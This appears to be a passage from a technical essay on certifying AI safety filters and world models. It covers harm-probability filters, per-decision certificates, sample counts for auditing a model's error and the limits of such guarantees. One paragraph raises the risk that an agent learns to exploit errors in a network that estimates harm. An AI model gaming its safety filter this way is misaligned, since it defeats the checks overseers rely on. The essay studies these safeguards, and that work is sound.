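A longer list makes this premise easier to satisfy but weakens the filter. Suppose a theory's prior weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits. Its prior weight is then about 10^−301, and for δ = 0.01 the filter has to consider theories with weights down to about 10^−303. Some of these will probably predict harm from almost any action.

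The same tension appeared in a small experiment in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and an episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 possible theories with equal prior weights, so a 95 per cent guarantee required α to be below 0.00005. The filter rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, but allowed most actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were then frequent. At large α, the filter overestimated the risk in most cases but usually underestimated it for actions with a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion, an error that an average over all actions would hide.

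Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for errors in the weights. Calculating the weights exactly is infeasible for large sets of theories, so they expect to train a neural network to estimate them. They ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit the network's mistakes. The designer would then need an error bound for that network instead of the world model.

### Certifying one decision

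Zhu and colleagues certify a proposed decision instead of the model because they consider overall accuracy the wrong thing to measure. Suppose one action succeeds half the time. A second action succeeds with probability 0.5 − ε/2, but the model predicts 0.5 + ε/2. The model's error is only ε, but however small ε is, the model wrongly ranks the second action above the first. Conversely, a model can be completely wrong about a variable that does not affect the outcome and still rank every action correctly.

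In this example the mistake lowers the chance of success by only ε/2. A small error can matter more when there is a hard safety limit. If the predicted state lies exactly on the limit, an error of 0.001 can mean the true state is past it.

Their rule compares a candidate behaviour with a reference behaviour and accepts the candidate only if

predicted advantage − bound on the model's effect − estimation error > 0.

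Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's next-state probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01 in total variation. Over H steps, the model's error can change the comparison by up to 0.01 × H(H − 1). For 10 steps this is 0.9, out of a maximum total reward of 10. For 100 steps it is 99 out of a maximum of 100, so the rule would reject almost every candidate.

**The price of the error bound.** To establish the figure of 0.01, Zhu and colleagues audit a system with a finite number of states. The auditor puts the real system in each state, takes each action and records the next state, n times for every state-action pair. With D states, m pairs and confidence 1 − α, accuracy a requires

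n = (D ln 2 + ln(4m/α)) / (2a²).

For 1,000 states, 10,000 pairs, an accuracy of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, the numerator is 693.1 + 13.6 = 706.7. Dividing by 0.0002 gives about 3.5 million samples per pair, or 3.5 × 10¹⁰ in all. At 1,000 samples a second, the audit would take over 13 months. The first term accounts for almost all of these samples, and it arises because the bound has to hold for each of the 2^1,000 possible sets of next states.

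These samples establish how closely the recorded frequencies match the real probabilities. Certifying every decision whose advantage exceeds the model's effect by the equivalent of 0.01 takes four times as many samples, about 14 million per pair, because the sampling error enters the comparison twice.

The formula assumes nothing about how neighbouring states are related, so it requires far more samples than a physical system needs. Rounding the states and actions of the running example to steps of 0.01 would give 2,001 states and 1.6 million state-action pairs. The audit would then need about 1.1 × 10¹³ samples, which would take more than 350 years at the same rate. The engineer in the earlier section proved an interval invariant with four samples by using the knowledge that the system is monotone.

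Testing for a single decision takes far fewer trials than the full audit. If the success probability of one action is the only unknown, and it is either 0.01 above or 0.01 below that of the alternative, about 15,000 trials of that action are enough to choose correctly 95 per cent of the time. No method can do this with fewer than about 1,660 trials, according to Zhu and colleagues' lower bound. The full audit, however, covers any number of later decisions about the same system, even if the model changes.

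In small simulated worlds, the rule cut harmful use of the model from 5.10 to 0.30 per cent over 11,520 requests. Zhu and colleagues also tested a calibrated version of the rule on two language-model agents that call software tools. With one of them, average task success was 91.6 per cent, compared with 80.1 per cent for the best competing rule.

If the error bound is calibrated, the theorem limits the share of all requests in which the rule accepts a harmful change. If that limit is 5 per cent and the rule accepts one request in ten, up to half of the accepted changes could be harmful. "Harmful" here means only that the candidate is no better than the reference on average. The certificate does not show that the reference is safe, so a filter would need a reference already known to be safe. Even if a candidate is better on average, the certificate does not rule out worse outcomes in rare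 cases.

### Impossible, expensive or untried

Some forms of the general bound are impossible without further assumptions. Finite data cannot bound the error at unsampled points without a restriction on how the error varies, and data from ordinary operation cannot show the effects of untried actions. Larger models and better automated theorem provers do not remove these limits. A prover can show that a conclusion follows from a premise about the world, but justifying the premise requires physical knowledge or measurement.

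Other forms of error bound can be obtained in principle but take a lot of work. An auditor can sample every state-action pair of a finite system if they can place the system in every state, and an analyst can calculate a tighter Lipschitz constant for a fixed network over a bounded set of inputs. Automation should speed up the calculation more than the audit, because most of the audit is time on the real machine.

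None of the works discussed here tries to certify a general-purpose model for one machine in one domain, which is the intermediate case. Doing so would take at least these steps.

1. Freeze the model, and choose a machine with few state variables that separate sensors can measure.
2. Add a fixed read-out that converts the model's predictions into those variables.
3. Describe every image that the camera could produce within the domain, and prove limits on the prediction's slope over that set.
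4. Combine these limits with physical limits on the real machine and a set of measured errors to obtain a disturbance set.
5. Build a tube filter on that set, with a terminal set that is invariant for the real machine, and monitor the error during operation.

The third step is probably the hardest, because dirt on the lens, a change in lighting or a passing person can all take the image outside the described set. The engineer should also build a small model of the same machine and compare its disturbance set with the general-purpose model's. If the small model's set is smaller, the engineer should base the guarantee on that model and can use the general-purpose model as the controller that proposes actions.
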